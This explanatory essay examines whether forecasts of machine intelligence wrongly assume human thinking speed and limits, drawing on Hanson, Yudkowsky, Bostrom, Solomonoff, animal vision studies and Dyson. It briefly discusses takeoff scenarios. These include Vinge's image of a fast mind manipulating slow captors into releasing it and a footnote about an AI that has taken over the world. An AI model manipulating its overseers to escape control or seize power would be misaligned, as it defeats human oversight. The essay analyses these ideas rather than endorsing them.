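# Human speed and human limits as assumptions in forecasts of machine intelligence

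## What it means to assume that other minds keep human time

Forecasts of machine intelligence estimate when AI systems will match human abilities and how quickly they will then surpass them. Humans are the only species forecasters know of that builds science and technology. They think at the speed of neurons and have needed decades or centuries for most of their large discoveries. Many forecasters assume without argument that machines would keep the same pace. Critics compare this to putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. Others reply that much progress depends on experiments, factories and laws, and would take years however fast anyone thought.

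The economist Robin Hanson's 2012 forecast, *AI Progress Estimate*, shows the assumption clearly. Hanson looked back over twenty years of his former field, the branch of AI that works with probabilities. The most impressive system he saw at its recent conference wrote sentences describing simple videos, and human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true. He guessed that in those twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration, and colleagues roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go, "at current rates of progress".

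The estimate depends on that last phrase. In 2012, the current rate was the rate at which human researchers worked with the computers they then had. Dividing the distance by that rate gives the right date only if research continues at the same pace to the end, even in years when machines might be doing much of a researcher's job. Hanson did state this condition. The arithmetic also assumes that progress is linear, but growing inputs can speed it up. For example, savings that grow by a tenth each year take only about 24 years to go from a tenth of their target to all of it, however long the first tenth took.

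Recent forecasts in mathematics have tended to expect results too late. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, might come in 2050. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced one on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude and written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Experienced forecasters had put the chance that any further Millennium Prize problem (a set of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis) would be solved by the end of the year at 10%. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was December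 2035 for a stricter event, in which an AI solves one of the seven alone and a journal publishes the proof.

This doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned from human pace. Tao's reason was about the problem itself, which he thought would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But the most obvious reason to expect a long wait was that human mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis in 167 years.

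### Speed, calendar and ceiling

Someone who says that a development "will take decades" may be relying on any of three logically separate assumptions, which people often treat as one.

One form of this assumption is that minds cannot think much faster than neurons allow. Brains are slow by some measures. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Applying that limit to minds built from something else takes a further assumption, which few people defend openly. People tend to make it without noticing when they picture an artificial researcher as a human colleague who needs an afternoon to read a paper and a night's sleep afterwards.

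A different assumption is that progress takes as much calendar time as it took humans. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post, rejects the idea that AI could go from below human level to far above it within days: "Scientific and engineering projects simply do not work over timescales that short." It argues that until machines reach human level, only human-level minds can do the research, so the research will go at the speed it always has. The post concedes that a simulated human mind running faster than real time might change this but, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expects machine intelligence to arrive before such simulations do. The argument is fair for progress up to human level, though weaker for the last stretch if machines take over parts of research early. It is also weaker for progress beyond human level, where the post relies on a separate point, that physical experiments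 take time, which would hold for a mind of any speed.

The computer scientist Michael Littman made a broader version of this argument in a 2015 interview, saying that superhuman intelligence would come through changes in the social, physical and intellectual fabric of society, and that "Changes like that take time". In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) agree that such changes take time but object to Littman's unstated assumption that they would take a long time, since even a gradual transition might take only ten or twenty years. The same assumption may explain an odd result from a large survey of AI experts, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap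 is long, because machines that outperform people at every task would also be better at putting machines to work. The respondents may have been thinking of laws or customers' preferences, and wording alone shifts answers to such questions by ten to fifteen years. But many of them probably assumed that adoption would proceed at its past speed.

The remaining assumption is that people are near the upper limit of ability, so a machine that caught up with them could improve little further. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) presents an argument for this assumption and then rejects it. According to the argument, humans outdo chimpanzees by so much because human ancestors crossed two thresholds. Language and writing let knowledge build up across many brains, and a capacity for abstraction let some of them grasp things like algebra. If a species can cross each threshold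 only once, a bigger brain or a better algorithm will not bring a second leap of the same size. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a theorem to this effect, that any mind at human level can think about anything thinkable, so fast computers in the story run fast minds but never superior ones.

Yudkowsky doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way over such thresholds, "rather than 10% or 0.03%", and points to abilities people lack, such as expanding onto new hardware, rewriting their own source code, or running very long chains of reasoning without error. He also answers the argument that all general-purpose thinkers are equivalent because any universal computer can simulate any other. A person who cannot understand linear algebra could, given endless paper and patience, simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, and would still not understand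 linear algebra. These points make a good case that abilities above the human level are possible. They don't establish how much a machine would gain from having them, and Yudkowsky grants that growth records alone can hardly settle that question. Machines have long surpassed people in some narrow fields. Boi Faltings, one of the researchers Hanson asked, said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability twenty years before.

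Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. In Egan's novel, minds run faster than neurons but stay within human limits. Yudkowsky remarks that if every astronomer thought twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. A machine could also think better than a person without thinking faster. So evidence that chips are faster than neurons does not show that science will speed up or that machines will outthink people.

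### The comparison with Copernicus

Critics of human-paced forecasts argue that the speed of human thought is one value in a wide range, and that it looks like the standard only because forecasters happen to think at that speed. The change they want resembles the one Copernicus made in 1543, when he published a system in which the Earth was one planet among several rather than the centre of the universe, and the length of its day was a fact about one planet's spin.

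"Copernican error" is a label for treating human speed and human limits as the standard for every mind. It is not an established technical term and has no single established source. It is named after Copernicus, who corrected the error in astronomy, rather than Ptolemy, who made it. The broader comparison between AI and the Copernican revolution is easier to trace. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, describe AI as a fourth "decentering" of humanity, after Copernicus moved people from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the pinnacle of life and Freud from full command of their own minds. Tao, quoted in *Copernicus Returns*, has spoken of "a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution". Both are mainly about how human intelligence ranks and how many kinds of intelligence there are, and much less about pace.

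The history is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the analogy. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* notes that the better theory can make worse predictions for a long time, and gives Copernicus's circular orbits as an example. The telescope provided no support until Galileo saw the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter. We can't work out how fast machines will go just by giving up human speed as the reference point, much as astronomers couldn't work out where the other planets were just by removing the Earth from the centre.

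Anthropomorphism means giving human traits to things that may not have them, as when a forecaster expects an AI to get bored during a long calculation. Anthropocentrism, by contrast, means taking humans as the measure of other things, as when a forecaster expects the calculation to take ten years because a university department would need that long. *Anthroponormativity* (2026) describes one form of anthropocentrism, the assumption that human intelligence is central to the definition of mind. One reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objected to its choice of units, writing that hours and weeks "seem like a somewhat Anthropocentric frame of reference".

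### Takeoff by the clock and by the economy

Human units of time have a proper use in forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by clock time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Clock time is a sensible measure because the length of a takeoff affects how people could respond. Measuring a takeoff in human years becomes a problem only when the forecaster also expects it to last as many years as human projects do.

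Bostrom models the process with a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Human pace enters the formula through the numerator, optimization power, but only to the extent that people, rather than machines, supply the effort.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* sets beside Bostrom's. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output doubles in four years at about 19% annual growth, and in one year at 100%. AI Impacts checked whether output had ever doubled in n years without first doubling within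 4n years. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

Writers mean different things by "slow". A four-year doubling of output followed at once by a one-year doubling would take five years, which is slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative. Output then jumps without a four-year doubling first, so Christiano's definition would count this gradual progress as a fast takeoff.

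Many scenarios of fast takeoff go back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and ability grows ever faster. His argument doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three such loops with different time lags, so how long an explosion takes depends partly on which loop drives it.

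### Faster, or just more

A baker with one oven who buys nine more can bake ten times as many loaves an hour, but each loaf takes just as long. Yudkowsky quotes a programmers' saying about the same limit: "Nine women can't birth a baby in one month." The extra ovens raise throughput, which is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. They don't change serial speed, which is how fast a series of steps can be done when each depends on the one before.

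Yudkowsky describes time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. On this view, serial depth, the number of steps that had to happen in order, separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first. The brain has little serial depth because its neurons fire only around a hundred times a second. Anything a person does within a second can involve billions of operations in parallel but only about a hundred in sequence.

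More minds can make up for some of this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by vote. The team played far better than its strongest individual members could have, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes the result as a sign of how poorly human efforts combine, though he concedes that the evidence is weaker than it looks because Kasparov read the team's online discussions during the game.

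AI could in principle provide both more researchers and faster ones. Suppose one laboratory runs a thousand copies of an artificial researcher for a day, and another runs a single copy a thousand times as fast for the same day. Both get a thousand researcher-days of work, but the fast copy can follow a line of thought that would take a person nearly three years, with each idea building on the last, while each of the thousand copies has only a day to think.

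The fast copy gains subjective time, which is the amount of thinking a mind does, expressed as the time a human would need for it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has taken over the world in four days and complains of having waited "twenty thousand subjective years" for a delivery of proteins. These figures imply that the AI thinks about 1.8 million times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky calls the complaint "implausibly anthropomorphic", and it is, because it gives the machine human impatience to show that it need not think at human speed. The conversion to human time is also rough, because a machine need not have the same speed advantage at everything. Yudkowsky notes that even an AI that thought more slowly than a person overall ought to be quick at arithmetic.

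Writers on these questions hold four main positions. Some argue that human timescales have no special status, so doubting that other minds will keep to them is an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but only avoids favouring a small, familiar part of the range of possibilities. Others go further and expect minds much faster than human ones to make centuries of progress in a few calendar years. Their opponents hold that the physical world would limit this pace, because even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, construction and institutions. A fourth group applies the Copernican principle, the rule against assuming without evidence that one's own position is special, to the fast forecasts. They argue that anyone who expects history's great transition within their own lifetime is also claiming a special position.

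## The argument that human timescales have no special status

Until recently, nobody had seen anything but a human do science, so people who doubt that the human pace is special have had to argue indirectly, from thought experiments, animals and general reasoning about probability. The oldest of these arguments is more than 160 years old and is not about machines.

### Lives a thousand times shorter or longer

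In October 1860 the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer opened the Russian Entomological Society with a speech on how to look at living nature. He argued that people can't help using themselves as the measure of nature, and that they took their units of length from fingers, feet and paces. Days and years come from the sky, but people judge a day long or short by how much they can do and notice in it. For von Baer the basic unit of time was the moment a person needs to become aware of a sense impression, which he put at about a sixth of a second, or a tenth at the shortest. The German word for a moment, *Augenblick*, means a glance of the eye. As evidence that awareness takes time, he recalled a passing sledge brushing against him in a dark lane. He felt the touch, then found himself lying against the bank with blood on his face and no sense of having fallen.

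Von Baer then asked how the world would look if only this unit changed. He imagined a life of eighty years, or 29,200 days, compressed into 29 days, with a pulse a thousand times as fast and as many sensations between heartbeats as before. Such a person could easily follow a bullet in flight. If born at new moon, he would watch the moon grow, shrink and vanish, and conclude in old age that all later nights would be dark. He would know of snow only from old books, and might doubt them, just as readers in 1860 doubted that ice had once covered much of Europe.

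If the life were another thousand times shorter, about 40 minutes, a person would never see grass or flowers change, and animals would seem to stand still. All the sounds that people now hear would vibrate too slowly to be audible. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening would tell his grandchildren that the sun had stood higher in his youth, that it would be gone within a generation or two, and that the human race would probably freeze.

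People who lived more slowly would make different mistakes. For someone who lived 80,000 years, a year would feel like eight and three-quarter hours. Plants would visibly grow, and the sun would cross the sky in about a minute, trailing fire like a meteor. If he lived a thousand times more slowly still, he would have 189 perceptions a year, about one every two days. He would see the sun only as a glowing arc that rose and sank with the seasons. Von Baer wondered whether such people would ever work out that a ball was moving along the arc.

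These imagined people have ordinary senses and intelligence. They go wrong because each assumes that whatever stays the same for a lifetime is permanent. A forecaster who treats decades as the natural length of a scientific project may be making the same kind of mistake.

Von Baer, however, held that the slower observer was nearer the truth, because nature has unlimited time and any human measure is too small for it. He wanted to persuade entomologists that an insect's whole development matters more than its form at any one moment. His thought experiment shows that the apparent pace of the world depends on the observer's tempo, but it gives no reason to believe that a mind could run at any of these speeds.

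### How fast animals see

Von Baer suspected that animals really do differ in this way. A rabbit's heart beats about twice as fast as a person's and a cow's about half as fast, so he supposed that rabbits experience considerably more in an hour than cattle do. Biologists now have a better measure, the critical flicker fusion frequency. They flash a light faster and faster until the animal, or its retina, responds as if the light were steady, and record the frequency in flashes per second, or hertz (Hz).

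Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected this figure for 34 vertebrates. The values include 14 Hz for the eel, 15 for the leatherback turtle, 39 for the brown rat, 60 for humans, 80 for dogs, 100 for pigeons and 120 for a species of ground squirrel. Humans are near the middle of the list, with fourteen species faster, eighteen slower, and the American red squirrel also at 60.

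Small animals, animals with a fast metabolism and animals active in bright light see faster, and together these factors account for about 79% of the variation in visual speed. Healy and colleagues explain the effect of size by arguing that a heavy animal can't turn quickly, so it would gain little from fast vision, which uses a lot of energy. Vision can also be too slow for an animal's own movement. One species of tiger beetle runs so fast that it loses sight of its prey and has to stop mid-chase to find it again.

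Later work extends the pattern beyond vertebrates. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) describes a study of 237 species in which flying animals had flicker rates about twice as high as those of animals that don't fly. Some insects and birds exceeded 200 Hz. A systematic review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, gives the extremes as 0.57 Hz for a land snail and 300 to 500 Hz for a beetle, a spread of more than 500 to one. The upper figure is doubtful because the researchers who measured it said it was not accurate.

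Other figures also need caution. *Temporal vision* accepts flicker fusion as a useful index of how fast different species see, but says many studies fail to properly record light level and temperature, which both affect the result. Body size and metabolism also don't explain the rates of some species. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* uses Healy and colleagues' data to predict a rate of 95 Hz for the pied flycatcher, but researchers have measured 146 Hz.

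A more basic problem is that seeing quickly is different from thinking quickly. Pigeons and rhesus macaques can both detect faster flicker than people can, but neither species does science. Other measures of tempo also give very different numbers. *What is it like to be a lizard?* measures how long an animal holds its gaze before shifting it, and finds an average of 6.5 seconds for a water monitor and 1.7 for a sea eagle. *Time May Move Differently Through Animal Minds*, a report on research from 2026, concludes that no single clock governs an animal's perception.

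Very different animals also seem to share some tempos. While filming fireflies in Thailand, researchers noticed crickets chirping at almost the same rate as the fireflies flashed, about 2.4 times a second. Their paper, *A widespread animal communication tempo may resonate with the receiver’s brain*, surveys published data and finds that many unrelated species signal at a steady 0.5 to 4 beats per second. The researchers suggest that neurons are the reason, and small model circuits built from typical neurons did respond best in that range. If they are right, we should expect similar timing in other creatures with neurons, but would have no such reason to expect it in a machine without them.

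The animal evidence supports only the claims that speed varies between species, that humans have no special place in the range, and that each species' speed depends on its body, energy supply and way of life. The measured speed of vision varies by a factor of hundreds, but forecasters who compare machines with brains often have factors of millions in mind.

### Cold minds and alien minds

Some predatory fish, such as swordfish, warm their eyes, which lets them see faster. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a general principle out of the link between warmth and speed in *Time Without End*, a 1979 paper on whether life could last forever in an expanding universe. Dyson assumed that if someone could copy a creature and its surroundings so exactly that only the energies changed, all shrinking by the same factor, the copy would live the same life, slower by that factor. Since temperature reflects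 the typical energy of a system's parts, the amount of subjective time that a creature gets through is the integral of its working temperature:

u(t) = f ∫₀ᵗ θ(t′) dt′

Here u(t) is subjective time up to clock time t, and θ is the working temperature in kelvins. The constant f is 1/300 per kelvin-second, so a creature at 300 K, close to human body temperature, experiences one unit of subjective time per second. A copy running at 3 K would take 100 seconds to experience one unit.

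Thinking slowly saves energy in this scheme. Dyson calculated that the power a creature needs falls with the square of its temperature. The copy at 3 K would use 10,000 times less power while thinking 100 times more slowly, so each thought would use a hundredth of the energy. Dyson concluded that beings who kept cooling down, and slept for long stretches to get rid of waste heat, could fit unlimited subjective time into a finite supply of energy. The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up undermined that conclusion, but it doesn't affect the definition of subjective time.

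The formula compares faster and slower versions of one design. It can't rank different designs, since a neuron and a transistor both work at roughly 300 K but the transistor switches about ten million times as often. Under the formula, very slow minds are as legitimate as very fast ones. A mind with plenty of time and little energy might do best to think far more slowly than a person, so giving up the human pace as a standard is not in itself a reason to expect fast minds.

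Some writers on extraterrestrial life think that non-biological minds may already be the most common kind. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020) that the greatest intelligences in the universe may be "postbiological", descended from civilisations that were once biological. The oldest civilisations could be billions of years older than ours, and Schneider thinks the change to postbiological life might take only a few hundred years. She also argues that silicon is the better medium, since neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second and transistors run at billions.

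The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* by comparing how long the biological and machine phases of a civilisation last. Human technological civilisation is a few thousand years old at most. Machines may overtake people within another century or two and might then last for billions of years. If the biological phase lasts 10,000 years and the machine phase a billion, someone who came across such a civilisation at a random moment would have about one chance in 100,000 of finding it still biological.

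All the inputs to that calculation come from a single case that is still in progress. Schneider acknowledges that humanity is the only example. Nobody has detected an alien civilisation of either kind, and nobody knows whether machine successors usually appear or how long they survive. The argument also leaves open how fast they would live. Rees and Livio suggest that electronic beings, which natural selection would not have shaped, might live "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. Such beings seem closer to Dyson's cold sleepers than to a mind that does centuries of thinking in days.

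How varied other minds seem also depends on what counts as a mind. Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, argues that storms in a planet's atmosphere carry out computations as sophisticated as those in a brain, so alien intelligence is all around us. Minds defined that broadly would vary enormously in speed. But a takeoff forecast depends on how fast things that do research can work, and storms don't do research. The known examples of things that do are humans and, recently, the AI systems they have built.

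### The antiprediction

With so few examples, a forecaster can ask what to believe before looking at any evidence. Yudkowsky tried this in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a December 2008 post that begins with a news report about a new Australian lottery. A reporter asked a man in the street his odds of winning, and he answered "Fifty-fifty", since either he would win or he wouldn't.

The man was using a real principle, the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. His mistake was to apply it to "win" and "not win", as if these were possibilities of equal size. He should have applied it to the millions of possible combinations of balls, only one of which wins.

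Telling the man that he will lose the lottery is an example of what Yudkowsky calls an antiprediction. It sounds like a confident prediction, and the man might demand proof, but it requires no special knowledge. The speaker is only refusing to give one combination a large share of the probability just because the man finds it interesting.

His next example is television science fiction, where a remarkable number of aliens have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. The prediction that aliens "won't look like humans" excludes only one small region in the range of possible bodies. It sounds like a specific claim because that region seems large to viewers, whose own bodies fall within it. Similarly, a prediction that aliens will have no sense of humour sounds as if it adds an odd feature to them only because every mind that people know well has a sense of humour.

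Yudkowsky then applies the idea to time, in response to the intuition that it would be absurd for an AI to go from below human ability to above it in less than a week. A week is about 10⁴⁹ Planck times, and a Planck time is the shortest interval with a clear meaning in current physics. On a scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, Yudkowsky sees "nothing special about the timescale that 200Hz humans happen to live on". 200 Hz is roughly the fastest rate at which neurons fire.

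The argument ends with numbers. Suppose that the AI starts out on processor cores running at 2 gigahertz, or two billion operations a second. Yudkowsky claims that if it improves itself explosively at all, it will probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ operations in sequence or more than 10¹⁹, because the region between the two is not a very wide target. Since these operations happen one after another, a simple division converts them into clock time:

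10¹⁵ operations ÷ (2 × 10⁹ per second) = 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days

10¹⁹ operations ÷ (2 × 10⁹ per second) = 5 billion seconds, or about 158 years

If human timescales have no special status, the takeoff should last less than a week or more than a century. Yudkowsky adds that an AI on the slower path would not matter much, because a faster one would overtake it.

### How the answer depends on the range

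The gap is a narrow target only if the whole range is much wider. The gap's upper end is 10⁴ times its lower end. A log-uniform prior, which gives every tenfold step in the range the same probability, is the natural way to make Yudkowsky's argument exact. A forecaster then has to decide where the range starts and stops.

| Range of possible takeoff lengths | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
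|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| One tick of a 2 GHz clock to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| One second to a billion years | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| One hour to a thousand years | 31% | 58% | 12% |

Over the range that Yudkowsky mentions, the gap gets only 7% of the probability, and his claim holds up well. But that range includes many impossible cases. A 2-gigahertz processor takes half a billionth of a second per operation, and 56% of the probability falls on takeoffs shorter than that. An AI cannot redesign itself before its hardware has completed a single operation. Excluding these cases roughly doubles the gap's share, to 15%.

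The narrowest range in the table is the easiest to defend as a description of what forecasters disagree about. Few people expect a takeoff to last less than an hour, and one that lasted more than a thousand years would hardly count as a takeoff. Within those limits, a takeoff of between six days and 158 years is more likely than not. That gap is not a small target, because it contains most of the scenarios in the debate, including every takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate and many that he would call slow.

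The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of range. If a forecaster gave the same probability to every year up to a thousand, instead of to every tenfold step, takeoffs shorter than six days would have a probability of about 0.002%, and takeoffs longer than 158 years would have 84%. A logarithmic scale is reasonable when nobody knows even the rough size of a quantity, but indifference alone doesn't require one. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the principle of indifference can give conflicting answers to the same question, depending on how the possibilities are divided up. The lottery avoids this problem because its machine treats every combination alike, which anyone can check by recording the draws, but no comparable process produces the lengths of takeoffs.

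Yudkowsky's last step, in which a faster AI overtakes the slow one, adds a further assumption. Indifference supports at most the claim that a takeoff will take less than a week or more than a century. Concluding that it will take less than a week requires a reason to think that a fast AI is possible and that someone will build one before the slow one has finished. Even an AI that took ten years would easily overtake a century-long project, and ten years falls within the range that the claim excludes.

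Readers at the time nevertheless took the conclusion to be "less than a week". One of them sent Yudkowsky $10 in a bet that would pay $1,000 if someone built a superintelligent AI without attention to its safety and the world didn't end. When others asked how long the world would have to survive, the reader proposed a week, because Yudkowsky seemed to think this was long enough.

### Why takeoffs and human plans may share a timescale

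The length of a takeoff depends partly on people, which the antiprediction does not account for. People build the first systems, pay for them and decide how long to train them. Suppose the cost of a given amount of training halves every year. A developer who starts a ten-year training run today will be no better off than a rival who waits nine years and then does the same training in about a week with the same yearly budget. So developers have good reason to avoid very long runs. They also have little reason to keep their most ambitious runs very short, because a company that can train a model in an hour can usually get a better one by training a larger model for a month. That leaves runs of weeks or months, which people chose to fit the human calendar.

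A process that people set up and pay for may well run on a human timescale, even though human timescales have no special place in physics. Similarly, television aliens look human because human actors play them. Someone who knew this would be right to expect an alien with two arms and two legs in next week's episode, even though only a small share of possible bodies have that shape.

This link should weaken as machines take over the planning, so human plans are a better guide to the start of a takeoff than to its end. If the cost of training halved every week instead of every year, even a training run of a few months would be a waste, and the best length for a run would shrink along with the time between improvements.

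One commenter on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* made a similar distinction. The commenter argued that the climb to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and Yudkowsky kept answering that the climb must eventually become much faster. Both can be true, because AI might take thirty years to reach the level of a gifted researcher and then go far beyond it in a month. That would be a thirty-year takeoff if measured from the first useful systems, but a one-month takeoff if measured from human level. The same commenter complained that Yudkowsky's arguments showed only that an explosive takeoff was possible, but that he wrote as if they showed it to be inevitable.

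Carl Shulman, another commenter, challenged the example about humour. He argued that some traits are useful to many kinds of mind, so many kinds of mind will have them, and humans probably have a good share of these common traits. Rhyme, for example, which may look like a human quirk, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike. So if humans have a trait, that is some evidence that other minds have it too. A third reader replied that probably few minds would benefit from humour, and asked what use a mind with no social life would have for it.

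Shulman's point also applies to speed. A human-like speed might be useful to many kinds of mind, or it might just be what neurons can manage. The animal studies give some evidence that it is useful, since species seem to see about as fast as their bodies can react. A robot of human size might gain little from planning its movements a million times faster than its motors can turn. That reason doesn't apply to a machine that proves theorems or writes software, because that work doesn't involve moving a body. So convergence is a reason to expect human-like speeds only in some kinds of work.

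Another commenter questioned the method itself, because describing a space of possible minds by listing attributes doesn't show which combinations of atoms would work. Similarly, a scale of possible durations from the Planck time to the age of the universe doesn't show how many steps it takes to make an AI better.

### What is left of the argument

Yudkowsky called the timescale argument "a pretty naive version" of the story and did not rest his case on it. He wrote that he felt safer with an antiprediction when several simple, separate arguments supported it, any one of which might be enough. One was that the pace of computing would change if computers did the research. Another was that human brains have only four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, whereas an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power. A reader replied that bottlenose dolphins have brains about the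 size of human brains and twice the size of other dolphins' brains, yet are not vastly more capable than their relatives.

The post also offers a test for how strongly to believe a clever argument. The test is whether it would be as outrageous for nature to reply "So what?" as for Mars to start orbiting the Sun in squares. The timescale argument does badly on it, because a takeoff that lasted three years wouldn't astonish anyone the way a square orbit would.

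The sound part of the argument is that forecasters should give reasons for the timescales they predict, and should not favour decades just because human projects take decades. Someone who expects a takeoff to last ten years should be able to name what will take that long, such as building factories or waiting for experimental results. Someone who expects a week should likewise be able to show that the work takes no more than about 10¹⁵ sequential operations. In his post, Yudkowsky doesn't derive that figure from anything about how an AI would improve itself.

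Fairly modest evidence would overturn the antiprediction. Even on the range from the Planck time to the age of the universe, the odds against a takeoff lasting between six days and 158 years are only about 14 to 1. An observation fourteen times as likely if the takeoff fell inside that interval as if it fell outside would make the odds even. Facts about how long it takes to train a model or build a chip factory could easily be that informative. On the range from an hour to a thousand years, a takeoff within that interval is more likely than not, even before considering any evidence.

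## The argument that faster minds would compress history

The argument from speed gives a reason to expect a fast takeoff rather than a slow one, which the antiprediction does not. Over the last thousand years, people went from water mills to spacecraft by making one discovery after another, while their brains stayed essentially the same. Each discovery took a certain amount of thinking, which people did at the speed of neurons. Minds that did the same thinking a thousand times faster would make the same discoveries in much less calendar time.

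This argument would work even if no mind could be cleverer than a person, because the fast minds would only have to discover what people would have discovered anyway. It does assume that thinking took up most of the time that discoveries needed, which is the part critics dispute.

### From more researchers to faster ones

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an early mathematical version. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years because of the work of a few thousand computer scientists, and that a community twice as large would double it in two. He then let artificial computer scientists join the community:

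dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured as the share of the original community it would buy at starting prices. A is about 0.17, which gives the four-year doubling when c is 1. More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys more of them each year.

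Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025, ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million. If someone then spent $10 million a year, c would reach infinity in about 11 years. The budget has relatively little effect on the wait. Spending ten times as much would shorten it to a little under five years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to about 21.

He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought that the community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. He asked readers to imagine a century of novelties, including relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers and computers, all arriving in one year. But the researchers in his equations become more numerous, not faster, so his comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers can do a century's work in a year. That assumption fails if the discoveries have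 to come in order.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, considered speed by itself. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over several years a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to his release. Five years of such planning would take less than three minutes of the captors' time. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity" because the prisoner's mind is ordinary except for its speed.

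The term "speed explosion" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) credits the argument to Solomonoff and quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own time. Two years after machines reach human level, their speed doubles. It doubles again after one more year, then after six months, and so on. Chalmers treats this as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, although the two would work well together. If each generation needed two subjective years to build a successor that was twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, infinitely many generations would fit into four calendar years. Physical limits rule out an infinite number, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

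Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a person does, only faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his passage saying that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would need only seconds to get through a book and half a day to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

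Most of these figures come from simple division. For example, a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. Bostrom's figure for a dropped teacup is too high. He writes that the 10,000-fold mind would watch it fall for several hours, but a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. The division also works only for work that consists entirely of thinking, so a thesis based on five years of fieldwork would still take five years.

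### Why time helps more than numbers

If a larger workforce could do everything a faster one could, speed would have no special importance. The case for speed therefore rests on Yudkowsky's view that serial depth is the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first. He mentions the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that natural selection made the British more conscientious before the Industrial Revolution, but considers it a small caveat.

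The world's population also grew more than twentyfold over that period, so the extra people might explain the progress as well as the extra time does. To separate the two, Yudkowsky compares 1930–1970 with 1970–2010. The later period had vastly more scientists, but he doubts the world changed more during it. He concludes that an extra decade helps science much more than extra staff, though he admits he knows most fields only from a distance.

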